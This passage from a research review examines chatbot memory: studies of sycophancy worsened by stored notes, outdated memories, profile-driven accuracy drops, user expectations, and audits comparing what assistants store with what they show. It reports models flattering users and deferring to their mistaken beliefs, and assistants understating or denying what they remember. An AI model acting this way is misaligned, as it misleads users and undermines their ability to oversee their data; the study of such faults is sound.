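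The median failure rates across all 18 models were 53%, about 97% and 16.5%. These rates don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because the researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail and, in the two harmful categories, counted a failure if any one of three attempts went wrong. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-4o rarely let an unrelated note distort an answer, but it failed to make full use of helpful notes in more than half of the cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did well at both, letting unrelated notes distort its answers only slightly more often than GPT-4o and using nearly every helpful note.

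Simple fixes tend to reduce one fault while worsening another. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model only notes above a certain similarity to the question, raising the cutoff to 60% cut how often unrelated notes distorted answers from 50% to zero, but the model then failed to use helpful notes 97% of the time. Having another model select the notes worked better, cutting distortion to 31% while failures to use helpful notes rose from 19% to 27%, but it barely reduced deference to the user's beliefs. An automated process that refined instructions using the models' mistakes produced the most balanced ones, which told the model to sort notes by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as fact.

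*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that people outperform models by 40 to 90 percentage points when judging whether and how to apply a remembered preference.

### Does memory make chatbots more sycophantic?

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they might have made the model sycophantic. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it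 overrode expert testers who felt that something was slightly off.

OpenAI said it had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but added that "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". Many later accounts suggest that OpenAI made a broader claim.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides some of that evidence. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used the study's chatbot for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from posts on a Reddit forum. In every case, the forum's readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each model answered without any context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile that the researchers had generated from that history. An answer counted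 as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
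| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was based on. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suspect may matter more than the information. Some models also became more agreeable when the researchers gave them conversations containing nothing about the user. The increase was 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5.1 hardly changed, so the effect isn't inevitable.

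By contrast, context made no difference on average to how closely students thought political explanations matched their own views. The match improved only when the model had correctly worked out a student's politics, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

The study has clear limits. The participants were all students, two weeks is short, and the researchers had to build their own memory profiles because companies don't let outsiders test their products' memory.

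Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, ran the closest later test, using three commercial memory services: Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They generated conversations in which a simulated user expresses a plausible mistake about science, medicine or morals, then asked the model a related question. They counted how often a model that had the right answer without context switched to the user's wrong one. GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of the moral questions when given the full transcript of the earlier chat, and on 41.2% when given Mem0's extracted notes instead. On science and medicine, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. All five models became more sycophantic with memory.

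The likely cause is that these services tend to store what the user believes and leave out the chatbot's correction. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the chatbot had supported the simulated user's moral mistake or argued against it. But when the user accepted the correction, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, because the retraction went into the notes too. When the user had been right, notes moved models from a wrong answer to the right one in 72% to 87% of the moral cases. So the notes push the model towards whatever the user thinks, and whether that improves its answers depends on whether the user is correct.

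In *Claude Memory*, Willison (2025) worried that a chatbot stuck on a bad idea would carry it into the next chat. He was relieved to learn that ChatGPT's history included only the user's messages, so the chatbot's own mistakes would not carry over. But that design also omits any corrections the chatbot made.

Chatbots that write their own notes can make their later answers worse. In an example from *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a user insists that throwing away belongings is never right, and the assistant goes along with it and writes the idea into the user's profile. A later chat then relies on the note without being able to see the original conversation.

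The evidence is mixed. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalised models were more emotionally validating in every setting. They also abandoned their positions more easily in debates, but were more willing to question the user's framing when giving personal advice. Details about a user's situation can give a model grounds to disagree with them.

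### Notes that have gone out of date

A saved note about a user can become false without anyone saying so. If a user's memory contains "lives in Leeds" and, from a year later, "lives in Bristol", a search for where the user lives will match both about equally well, because similar wording doesn't show which note is current. *StaleBench* (2026) tested this with real facts that had changed over time and found that the search returned the outdated version 53% of the time, no better than chance.

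Background rewriting, which OpenAI now uses, is meant to solve this, and the rise to 75.1% on its test of accuracy over time suggests that it helps. It works best when there is a date to go by, as with a trip in July, but many changes don't have one. Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. *STALE* (2026) focuses on changes that users imply but don't state, and describes the general problem of tracking them as far from solved.

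Mistakes of this kind are also harder to spot than errors about public facts, which a user can look up. If a chatbot relies on an old address or a former job without saying so, the answer may just seem a little unhelpful.

### Answers that depend on who the user is

Memory often includes a user's age, job, religion or family circumstances. These details should sometimes affect the answer, but *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions where they shouldn't. The researchers used a standard test of emotional understanding, with questions such as how a man named Kevin probably feels about an unexpected promotion. They removed any question whose answer might reasonably vary with the user's background, then gave 15 models the test with different user profiles in memory. Some profiles described wealthy, well-connected people, and others described people facing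 hardship.

Adding a user profile significantly changed accuracy in 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with an advantaged user's profile and 77.4% with a disadvantaged user's. Llama 3.2 90B fell from 84.9% to 64.9% with the advantaged profile and 62.2% with the disadvantaged one. For both models, adding either profile lowered accuracy far more than switching between profiles did. The gap between users was larger in some other models, at about five points for DeepSeek-R1. The effects of religion, age and gender varied by model. DeepSeek-R1 did better for Christian users than for Muslim ones, while a small Qwen model did better for Muslim and non-binary users.

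These models are now old, and the profiles were invented. Still, someone who tells a chatbot that she is a single mother with two jobs probably doesn't expect it to become worse at reading other people's feelings. Fang and colleagues reduced the gap in two small models by training them on examples that ignored irrelevant personal details, but the models then became slightly worse at following instructions.

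### Does memory feed delusions?

Journalists have reported on people who developed or deepened false beliefs during intensive conversations with chatbots. Jain and colleagues cite a *New York Times* account of a man who, over 300 hours with ChatGPT, became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. Such reports are good evidence that something went badly wrong for the person involved, but poor evidence about memory, because in a very long conversation the model's input already includes much of the earlier text. The same caution applies to lawsuits, because a complaint sets out one side's allegations and doesn't measure whether memory worsened a delusion.

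*DelusionEval* (2026) tested chatbots on 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. Current models still behaved in ways associated with those spirals. The test measures how chatbots respond to a long history, but it doesn't measure how much a memory feature contributes to this behavior. The 18 people also came forward themselves, so they are not a representative sample.

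*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs perfectly rationally over 100 rounds of conversation. This user still becomes confident in something false much more often when the chatbot is sycophantic than when it is impartial. If memory makes some chatbots more sycophantic, as Jain and Bensal's teams found, it could plausibly make such spirals more likely. But that argument combines experiments on students and simulated users with a mathematical model. Neither of the two delusion studies compares the same conversations with memory on and off, which would be necessary to measure how much memory contributes to the harm.

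## What do people expect a chatbot to remember?

In interviews, people usually like the idea of a chatbot that saves them from repeating themselves, but many dislike what they find when they look at what it has saved. Few can describe how its memory works. No published survey seems to measure what share of users want memory on, off or limited to certain topics, which is the most important figure for a debate about defaults. The research consists mainly of interviews with 12 to 20 people, along with some larger surveys about chatbot privacy in general, so it shows what people expect better than it shows how common each expectation is.

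### How people think memory works

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the search-and-insert method described earlier.) The interviewees had four different ideas of what memory is.

Some interviewees thought a chatbot's memory lasted only as long as one conversation. Zhang and colleagues worry that people who believe this will share more sensitive things, expecting them to vanish when the chat ends. That is plausible, though the interviews didn't measure it. The belief does lead people to open a new chat when a chatbot gets stuck on a bad instruction, but with memory on, the instruction may carry over.

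Others thought that their conversations were used to train the model and became part of it. This confuses memory with training, although OpenAI may also train on remembered information unless the user opts out. These people tended to worry more, because they imagined their details staying in the model permanently and perhaps reaching other users.

A few people, often with some technical background, thought of memory as a process that works on what they type. One described a system that picks out the points it needs and puts them in a separate "memory", which is more or less how saved memories work. Others had no idea how memory worked. One interviewee wasn't sure a memory function existed, and another, who worked on AI research, had never used it.

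Uncertainty about what chatbots remember isn't limited to young people or to China. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States, in their twenties to seventies, for *When Disability Disclosure Travels*. Most were experienced with technology, and several worked in software or assistive technology, but one learned only during the interview that assistants keep memories. Another had memory on but rarely noticed when ChatGPT saved something. A blind participant had probably never told ChatGPT about being blind, and thought it had picked this up from uploaded documents.

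People also misunderstand deletion. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. The recruitment material didn't mention privacy, to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Many respondents believed that when they deleted data or opted out of training, the company could make its model unlearn their information. The survey was about chatbot privacy in general, but anyone with this belief is likely to expect too much of a "delete memory" button. One of Zhang's interviewees, by contrast, doubted that deleting a memory on screen removed it from the company's database. Judging by Jarin and colleagues' deletion tests, this interviewee was probably closer to the truth.

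### Seeing what the chatbot has kept

*AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that automatic memory differs from what people expect. In interviews with 20 ChatGPT users from diverse backgrounds, most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. Participants said that, unlike a person's memory, ChatGPT's doesn't forget, is detailed and accurate, and has no emotions. "Accurate" overstates it, since stored notes easily go out of date. Participants also thought that being remembered by a chatbot could help build a relationship, much as it does between people.

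Their surprise makes sense. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT saved most memories without being asked, and someone who has never asked a chatbot to remember anything has little reason to expect a long record. But their surprise doesn't mean they wanted the feature off. A list of facts about oneself can be uncomfortable to read even if every entry is harmless and some are useful. The participants asked for memory that they could see, access and control more easily.

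### What people are glad to have remembered

People mostly want to avoid repeating themselves. Zhang's interviewees liked the idea of working on a large assignment without pasting in the same material each time or repeating definitions they had already given. Some also wanted a chatbot that felt like someone who knows them, and Zhang and colleagues report that this often outweighed privacy concerns.

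Some disabled users find memory especially helpful. Seven of Taheri's 12 participants welcomed an assistant that remembered information about their disability or body between conversations. One was pleasantly surprised when ChatGPT remembered a wheelchair and suggested accessible outings. A blind participant planned to pay for ChatGPT partly to avoid having to keep reminding it. Some participants type slowly, and Taheri and colleagues argue that memory is an accessibility feature for them. A company that weakens memory to protect privacy should therefore consider that these users would have to type more.

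These participants didn't usually think of this as telling the chatbot their diagnosis. When Taheri asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the 12 first described an instruction they had given it, such as to leave out asterisks because they use a screen reader. The participant with the wheelchair had never named the underlying condition, because nothing had required it. Similarly, the woman with coeliac disease might tell a chatbot only that she needs gluten-free food. A chatbot can provide most of the benefit by storing the need without the diagnosis, although the need will often reveal the diagnosis.

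People who use chatbots for emotional support also tend to want them to remember past conversations. In *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents (2025)*, all 14 participants wanted the chatbot to store past conversations in some form, though some had concerns and one suggested that it ask permission before saving them. In Shimgekar and colleagues' stress-support study, described above, both groups wanted the chatbot to remember more of their conversations. One participant without the wearable ring wanted it to look for patterns of stress across past chats.

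People who want a chatbot to remember past conversations disagree about how much it should remember. Participants in *Customizing Emotional Support (2025)* noticed that their chatbots had forgotten some conversations. One wanted the chatbot to preserve everything, good times and bad. Another wanted users to decide whether a given conversation could affect later ones. A third wanted to block some memories for a while and bring them back later, since people are not always ready to revisit the same things.

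People's feelings about memory may also change as they use it. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations? (2026)*, users of AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, said they gradually shared more as they grew comfortable, partly because the companion remembered them. One was more careful with ChatGPT, which seemed more like an intelligent box to put information into. So what people say they would tell a chatbot before memory is on may differ from what they tell it after months of use. A company that switches memory on by default may therefore change the behaviour it later cites as evidence of what users want.

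### What people want it to forget

Zhang's interviewees were fairly relaxed about a chatbot remembering coding formats, writing conventions or the key points of a textbook. They didn't want it to remember identity numbers, bank cards, home addresses or political views, and several also mentioned unpublished papers and research projects. European law doesn't treat a student's unpublished thesis as sensitive, as it does health or religion, but the thesis may be the most valuable secret that student tells a chatbot.

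Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, studied this more systematically. They collected accounts of 179 incidents from 146 US adults who had wanted an AI to forget something they had told it, and sorted the incidents into 15 categories. No new category appeared after the first 96 participants, so the list is probably fairly complete for people like these. It includes categories that privacy law and companies' own memory policies leave out, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences and stigmatised or taboo activities. Claude's default exclusions, for example, may not cover a long account of a humiliating break-up.

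Xu and colleagues warn that their counts don't measure how common these wishes are, because they screened out everyone who had never wanted a chatbot to forget anything. The study does show what people regret leaving in a chatbot's memory, and why temporary chats only partly solve the problem. People often share a sensitive detail because the task needs it, and realise they don't want it kept only afterwards, when it is too late to start a temporary chat.

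In other cases, people are happy for the chatbot to know something and object only to where it turns up. One of Taheri's participants uses Gemini for nutrition advice. When they asked it for a place to have dinner with a friend, it told them the suggestion didn't fit their diet. The same person once mentioned having caregivers, and now every reply about drinking water ends with a reminder to ask them to loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. Another participant does research for clients, and an assistant began to treat the clients' details as the participant's own, including jobs at organisations where the participant had never worked. In *Before Bringing It Up (2026)*, users of AI companions similarly objected to a companion returning to matters they considered resolved.

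Taheri and colleagues interpret these cases with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. If a person mentions a diet while planning meals, memory makes that detail available outside meal planning too. Participants expressed a similar idea. One thought it was fine for an old detail to come up if it was related to the question, but off-putting if it wasn't, and wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing the detail up.

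A list of forbidden topics works well for bank card numbers, which people don't want to see in a later chat, but badly for a person's diet, which they may want the chatbot to remember in one conversation and ignore in the next.

### What people do to protect themselves

Zhang's interviewees protected themselves mainly by controlling what they typed. Some withheld important personal details, and some disguised information, for example by removing whatever would identify a person before pasting in a document. Others avoided memory altogether. One said they would rather each request stood alone. Another, working on code, started again in a new environment because the chatbot kept applying the first requirement to everything that followed.

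Taheri's participants went to more trouble. One used different assistants for business and personal life, and separate instances for separate clients, preferring to correct an assistant that knew too little than to sort out one that had mixed two things up. Another used ChatGPT without an account and restated their needs in every session to keep it from building a profile of them. A third regularly asked each assistant what it knew, found the answers about 90% right, and corrected the rest. These checks may still miss things, because Jarin and colleagues found that the memory users can see holds about a fifth less than the products store.

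Most people probably do far less than this. Only 7% of Malki's respondents, or about 15 people, had opted out of letting companies train models on their data, and few took other protective steps. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and found a wide gap between how worried people were and how they behaved. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults. Many didn't know how companies used their data or that they could opt out, and a third used chatbots in ways that could expose them to attacks.

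The surveys mostly suggest that people leave privacy settings unused for reasons other than indifference. Malki's respondents described feeling cynical about privacy and overwhelmed by the technology, and many had wrong ideas about what the settings did. An unused switch is weak evidence of consent if the user doesn't know it exists or thinks it does something else. Some people don't really mind, whatever they tell researchers. One of Taheri's participants had thought about the company behind the assistant and didn't care, and one of Zhang's had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it.

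Some people also can't easily limit what they tell a chatbot. A blind participant in Taheri's study told assistants as little as possible, but pointed out that a sighted spouse and a paid service that describes images made this easier. Someone with neither may have to share more to get the same help.

### Would more controls help?

Zhang's interviewees wanted a great deal of control over a chatbot's memory. Different people asked to approve memories before the system keeps them, edit and sort them, set deletion dates, and choose which memories apply to a task. They also wanted to see what the chatbot had inferred about them and how confident it was, and to be warned when a new memory was about to replace an old one. Interviewees differed on how fine the controls should be but, according to Zhang and colleagues, agreed that the current ones fell far short.

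Taheri's participants were less enthusiastic. The interviewer described a control on each message for whether the assistant should remember it. Of the eight people who discussed this idea, four turned it down, and they did so for different reasons:

- One couldn't say in advance when a detail would be relevant, and so couldn't have set the control correctly.
- One would never use it, because they rarely noticed the assistant saving anything in the first place.
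- One was content with memory as it was.
- One didn't want the assistant to remember them at all.

These four people don't all favor automatic memory, since one would prefer none. Another couldn't predict what would be relevant, which is the most serious problem for controls of this kind. Whether a user's diet matters depends on a later question they haven't thought of yet, so asking them to choose when they share it is too early.

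Another idea was separate personas or sessions that don't share memory. One participant thought controls over what sessions share would probably be "overwhelming" and added that sometimes the less they knew, the better. Yet the same person wanted a way to make the assistant forget health symptoms, especially intimate ones. Participants agreed much more about being able to see what the assistant had stored. All five who discussed this were in favour, and one said it might make them willing to share more. Another was happy for ChatGPT to remember everything as long as nobody else could get into the account.

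The two studies may have reached different results partly because their participants were asked different questions. Zhang's team asked people to describe an ideal system, where it's easy to add another feature. Taheri's participants had to imagine using a particular control every day. The two groups of participants were also very different, and the designs in Taheri's study came from the interviewer, so it would be rash to conclude that users in general don't want fine control.

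Xu and colleagues had 15 people try a system that let them choose categories to keep out of memory, as well as the usual method of deleting memories afterwards. Participants found the category rules easier to use and had a clearer idea of what the system would remember. Setting the rules still took effort, but only once instead of after every conversation. All 15 had previously wanted a chatbot to forget something, so they were a receptive audience.

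Tran and colleagues showed people short invented scenarios, varying one detail at a time. Safeguards such as anonymising the data affected how acceptable people found it to share chatbot conversations. It made no significant difference whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company, whether the purpose was research or advertising, or what the conversation was about. This seems to conflict with Xu's and Taheri's interviews, in which participants cared a lot about subject and setting. However, those interviews were mostly about the chatbot's own later replies, while Tran's scenarios were about passing conversations to someone else. People may well apply simple rules to companies and more detailed ones to an assistant they talk to every day.

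Taheri and colleagues found something similar within single interviews. Six participants felt freer with an assistant than with other people, because it needed the facts and wouldn't judge them. Three told it less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they were thinking about the company that stores the conversation. Taheri and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents preferred an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of the disabled respondents preferred it if a technology company would receive the images. The survey was not about memory, but it suggests that answers to "should a chatbot remember this?" depend heavily on whether the question mentions who else gets the information.

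### Do these findings bear on the default?

Most of this research is about controls. People may want to edit memories, see their sources or exclude certain topics whether memory starts on or off. Fewer findings bear on the default, and they support different choices. People value continuity, which is a reason to have memory on. But some don't know memory exists, and most of Chen's participants didn't like what they found, which are reasons to ask them first.

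| Study | Who took part | Method | Findings that bear on the default | Findings that bear only on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 18 young Chinese users | Interviews | Some thought memory ended with the chat | Approval, editing, expiry dates |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 ChatGPT users | Interviews | Most had an unpleasant surprise | Visibility and easier access |
| Taheri and colleagues | 12 disabled US adults | Interviews | Seven welcomed memory; one hadn't known of it | Disagreement over controls for each message |
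| *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* | 14 participants, India | Interviews | All wanted some storage | One wanted a request for permission |
| Xu and colleagues | 146 US users, then 15 | Survey, then a test of a prototype | None, because everyone had wanted something forgotten | Topics to exclude; rules set once |
| Malki and colleagues | 211 UK users | Survey | Few people change a related setting | Wrong beliefs about deletion |
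| Tran and colleagues | 300 US ChatGPT users | Survey with vignettes | None directly | Safeguards when companies share chats |

Malki's 7% may be the most important figure for choosing the default, even though it is about training. If people change the memory setting about as rarely, the company's choice will decide the setting for nearly everyone, and the few who turn memory off won't show much about what the rest would have chosen. The 7% isn't an estimate for memory itself, though, because memory is more visible than training and people may react to it differently.

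The research as a whole has several weaknesses. *Beyond PII (2025)* describes research on users of these chatbots as mostly small interview studies and single-country surveys. The samples lean towards students and people who are good with technology. In *Beyond the Hype*, Joy, Sheehan and Ammari (2026) interviewed nine early buyers of AI gadgets and assistant services, all men, and found that these enthusiasts too were unsure what such an assistant should remember. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Western users would be more cautious than their Chinese interviewees, but they didn't test this.

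The products have also changed since some of the interviews. Some of Zhang's interviewees were still using GPT-3.5. One complained that ChatGPT wouldn't tell them which memories it had used, a problem partly addressed by the list of sources it now shows below a reply. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization (2026)* reports that by September 2026 ChatGPT had moved from individual memory entries to a summary. A summary might well surprise users less than a long list, even if the product stores just as much.

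A harder problem is that people who learn about memory from an interviewer are giving a first reaction. They might become less worried after a few weeks of useful answers, or more worried after an old remark turns up somewhere embarrassing. *Ghost of the past (2024)* partly deals with this through a questionnaire. Participants described the privacy threats they saw in chatbot memory, read a few sentences about how memory works, and then answered the question about threats again. This separates what people already believed from what they think once they know how memory works, but it can't show how they would feel after using the feature for a while.

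The most useful data may already exist. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States to study how personalisation changes a chatbot's answers. Their questionnaire asked ChatGPT users whether they had known about memory and whether they would use it. It ended with instructions for turning personalisation off, and users could say they preferred to keep it on. Gemini users got a very similar version. These questions are close to the ones this section needs answered, but the paper doesn't report the responses. The sample is also limited, because half of the people who started the survey didn't finish it. Some of them were reluctant to create or log in to a chatbot account, and they may be the people most likely to want memory off.

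## What do assistants store, and can people see and delete it?

People who look at a chatbot's memory page often dislike what they find, but the page may show only part of what the product can recall. In June and July 2026, researchers got several assistants to reveal personal details that were missing from their memory lists. Some assistants still gave correct details two days after the researchers deleted the chats and stored notes.

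Most of the evidence comes from three audits. Two used real ChatGPT records that people had downloaded and donated, so they show what happens in ordinary use. The third used invented people, which let the researchers test five products in the same way.

### Who decides what ChatGPT saves

Dash and colleagues studied 80 people from a larger collection of donated records. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe starting the collection by recruiting 300 ChatGPT users and paying them five dollars each to donate their conversations. Everyone had held at least 100 conversations and used ChatGPT for at least 90 days. The sample therefore leaves out casual users, and probably people who consider their chats too private to share.

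The team's keyword search found user requests for only 84 of the 2,050 memories. The memories came from 65 of the 80 people, and the requests came from 25. The team counted the other 96% of memories as ones ChatGPT had saved without being asked.

The search misses requests phrased in other ways, and it might count a question about a shoe store as a request. The search terms listed in the paper are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some of their requests.

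Other methods give similar results. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, a September 2026 study of health information in ChatGPT, identified users' requests to save something by using phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. It found a request behind 4.64% of 7,051 memory records from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Garimella's June 2026 analysis, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, used a language model to label what appears to be the same group's memories, and found signs of a request in only 0.6%. Garimella counted 12,112 separate memories, whereas the September study seems to have combined notes from the same conversation. The share varies with the method, but on every count ChatGPT made at least 95% of the decisions about what to save.

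OpenAI has given inconsistent accounts of how ChatGPT saves memories. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) told users they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it "pick up details itself". But *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, an OpenAI help page from mid-2026, still described saved memories as details that users had "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. The September researchers criticise OpenAI for presenting memory as something users direct. The criticism fits the help page, but OpenAI had announced automatic saving from the start.

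The September researchers also tested the notice that ChatGPT shows when it saves a memory, and found that it didn't always appear. They don't say how many times they tested it, so this is weak evidence about how often users miss a new memory.

### How sensitive are the notes?

Garimella found that about 65% of stored memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works.

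Dash and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label each memory using the definitions in European data protection law. It labeled 28% of memories as containing personal data, such as names, and 7% as containing special category data, most often about health. Over half of the participants had at least one special category detail in memory, and 35% had something about their health.

The 28% is best read as the share of notes that name or describe someone in an identifying way. The share that is legally personal data is higher, because almost any note tied to an identifiable person's account counts, including a preference for short answers. When two researchers labelled 100 English-language memories themselves, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time, so the true figure could be well above or below 28%.

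GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of memories. The label covered emotions, beliefs and intentions, but nearly three-quarters of these memories recorded a "desire", which the researchers defined to include ordinary preferences, so a liking for bullet points could count. Other memories were intimate, including one that recorded a fear of failure over career decisions and another that said the user felt lonely despite having friends and family. The model agreed with people on 93% of these labels, so the doubt is mainly about what the category means.

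ChatGPT saved more sensitive information than OpenAI's policy at the time suggested. In 2024 the company said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked, and its help pages still said much the same in January 2026. But about 144 of the 2,050 memories (7%) were sensitive, and the keyword search found only 84 requests to save anything. Even if every request had concerned something sensitive, which is very unlikely, users would not have asked for about 60 of the sensitive memories. By June 2026, OpenAI's help page had moved closer to ChatGPT's actual behavior, saying that sensitive information may appear in memory if users share it.

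Serious cases are rare, but Garimella found lists of psychiatric drugs with their doses, and a database username and password saved word for word from a student's homework. Just over a quarter of the users had notes that identified somebody else, such as a child, an ex-partner or a colleague. The people identified have no memory page to check and probably don't know the notes exist.

Details that may each reveal little, such as a home city, an employer and a spouse's name, could also be enough to find someone when combined. Garimella used a language model to rate this risk for the 577 people who had at least three memories. It rated the risk high for 13 of them and medium for 83%. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass, done in a few hours with spot checks, so the examples are more reliable than the percentages.

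### Does memory make health information riskier?

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, the largest of the three audits, covers 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people who donated their ChatGPT histories in February 2026. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a model they could run on their own computers, to sort any health information in the users' messages into seven categories and score the privacy risk from 1 to 5. They then did the same with the memories to compare what people typed with what ChatGPT kept.

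About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information. The model gave one of the two highest risk scores to 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memories, so the tables don't support the researchers' conclusion that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk medical details.

They also report that 41% of memories contain health information, about twice the rate in conversations. That figure is probably much too high. The model that labelled the memories also gave 82% of them the lowest score, which is meant for text with no personal health information. At least 1,608 of the 2,899 memories labelled as health disclosures therefore received a score that contradicts the label. Most of the 2,899 fell into a category for age, gender or occupation mentioned as medical background, which could easily have included a note that the user is a 30-year-old teacher.

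The scoring had other problems. The instructions told the model to assume that any symptom or drug was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so a nursing student's question could count as a disclosure. But the researchers had already removed names and places to protect the donors, which hid some of the identifying details they wanted to count. Two researchers checked 200 of the labels and judged 94% correct, but they were reviewing the model's answers rather than labelling the text from scratch, which tends to overstate the model's accuracy.

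The study is more convincing when it argues that assistants may use information for longer than users expect. Someone who asks about a cough expects it to stop coming up once they recover, but ChatGPT may save a note that they have a persistent dry cough and use it months later. The study's few examples, in which a model replaced identifying details with invented ones, show that this can happen but not how often.

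### Do the notes match what the user said?

The memories that assistants store usually reflect what users said, although the best-known figure for this is easy to misread. Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory appear somewhere in the user's history, but they report this as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users said. The history includes earlier memories, so a note that repeats an old mistake would score well. Long histories also contain most common words. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

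A better measure is their second test, in which GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated directly or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The researchers found that some of the low ratings were unfair, because ChatGPT had taken the detail from an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. Other low-rated memories were guesses. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana, which is probably true but isn't what the user said.

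### Rewording a question to reveal less

Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what memory ChatGPT might save from a message before the user sends it. The tool warns the user if the memory would be sensitive and suggests a less personal wording of the message. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

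The team tested the tool on 36 messages that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the reworded messages less revealing than the originals, and two researchers found that 87% to 91% of the reworded messages still got a useful answer, depending on the version of the tool. The test was small and left out messages that depended on a long earlier conversation.

Rewording a question to remove personal details works best when the question is general. In one donated message, a woman gave her age, her symptoms and the result of a blood sugar test. Removing those details would protect her, but a useful answer depends on them. OpenAI would still receive the reworded question from her account and could connect her with the subject.

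### What users can see

The donated records show only ChatGPT's saved memories, so researchers can't use them to find out whether a product stores more than it lists. To test this from the outside, Jarin and colleagues invented two people, each with 83 personal details ranging from a favourite food to a passport number, an illness and a history of drug use. They chose unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess, though it could still guess something like gender by chance.

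A program then posed as these people in chats with five assistants on free accounts. It mentioned the details in passing during ordinary tasks and never asked the assistant to remember them. The researchers deleted the chats to isolate what each product had stored separately. They then read the memory list, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each detail. They counted a detail as stored if it appeared even once in any of these checks.

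| Assistant | Details stored, out of 83 | Shown in the memory list | Given in reply to "What do you remember about me?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 26 |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 14 |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 15 |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 5 |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | 35 |

In the tests by Jarin and colleagues, the visible memory of five products listed only 86 of the 203 details they had stored, or 42%. ChatGPT listed about half of its stored details. The abstract gives a much smaller gap, with visible memory revealing around 20% fewer details than the assistants store, and the paper elsewhere puts the average gap at 21.2%. The tables show that this is a gap of 21 percentage points, measured against all 83 details, not just those each product had stored.

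Claude came closest to showing everything, and it also stored the least. But when asked, it named only five details, although its list had 21. An assistant's denial is also weak evidence that it lacks a detail. Copilot said it didn't have one invented person's date of birth, then gave it in reply to a different prompt.

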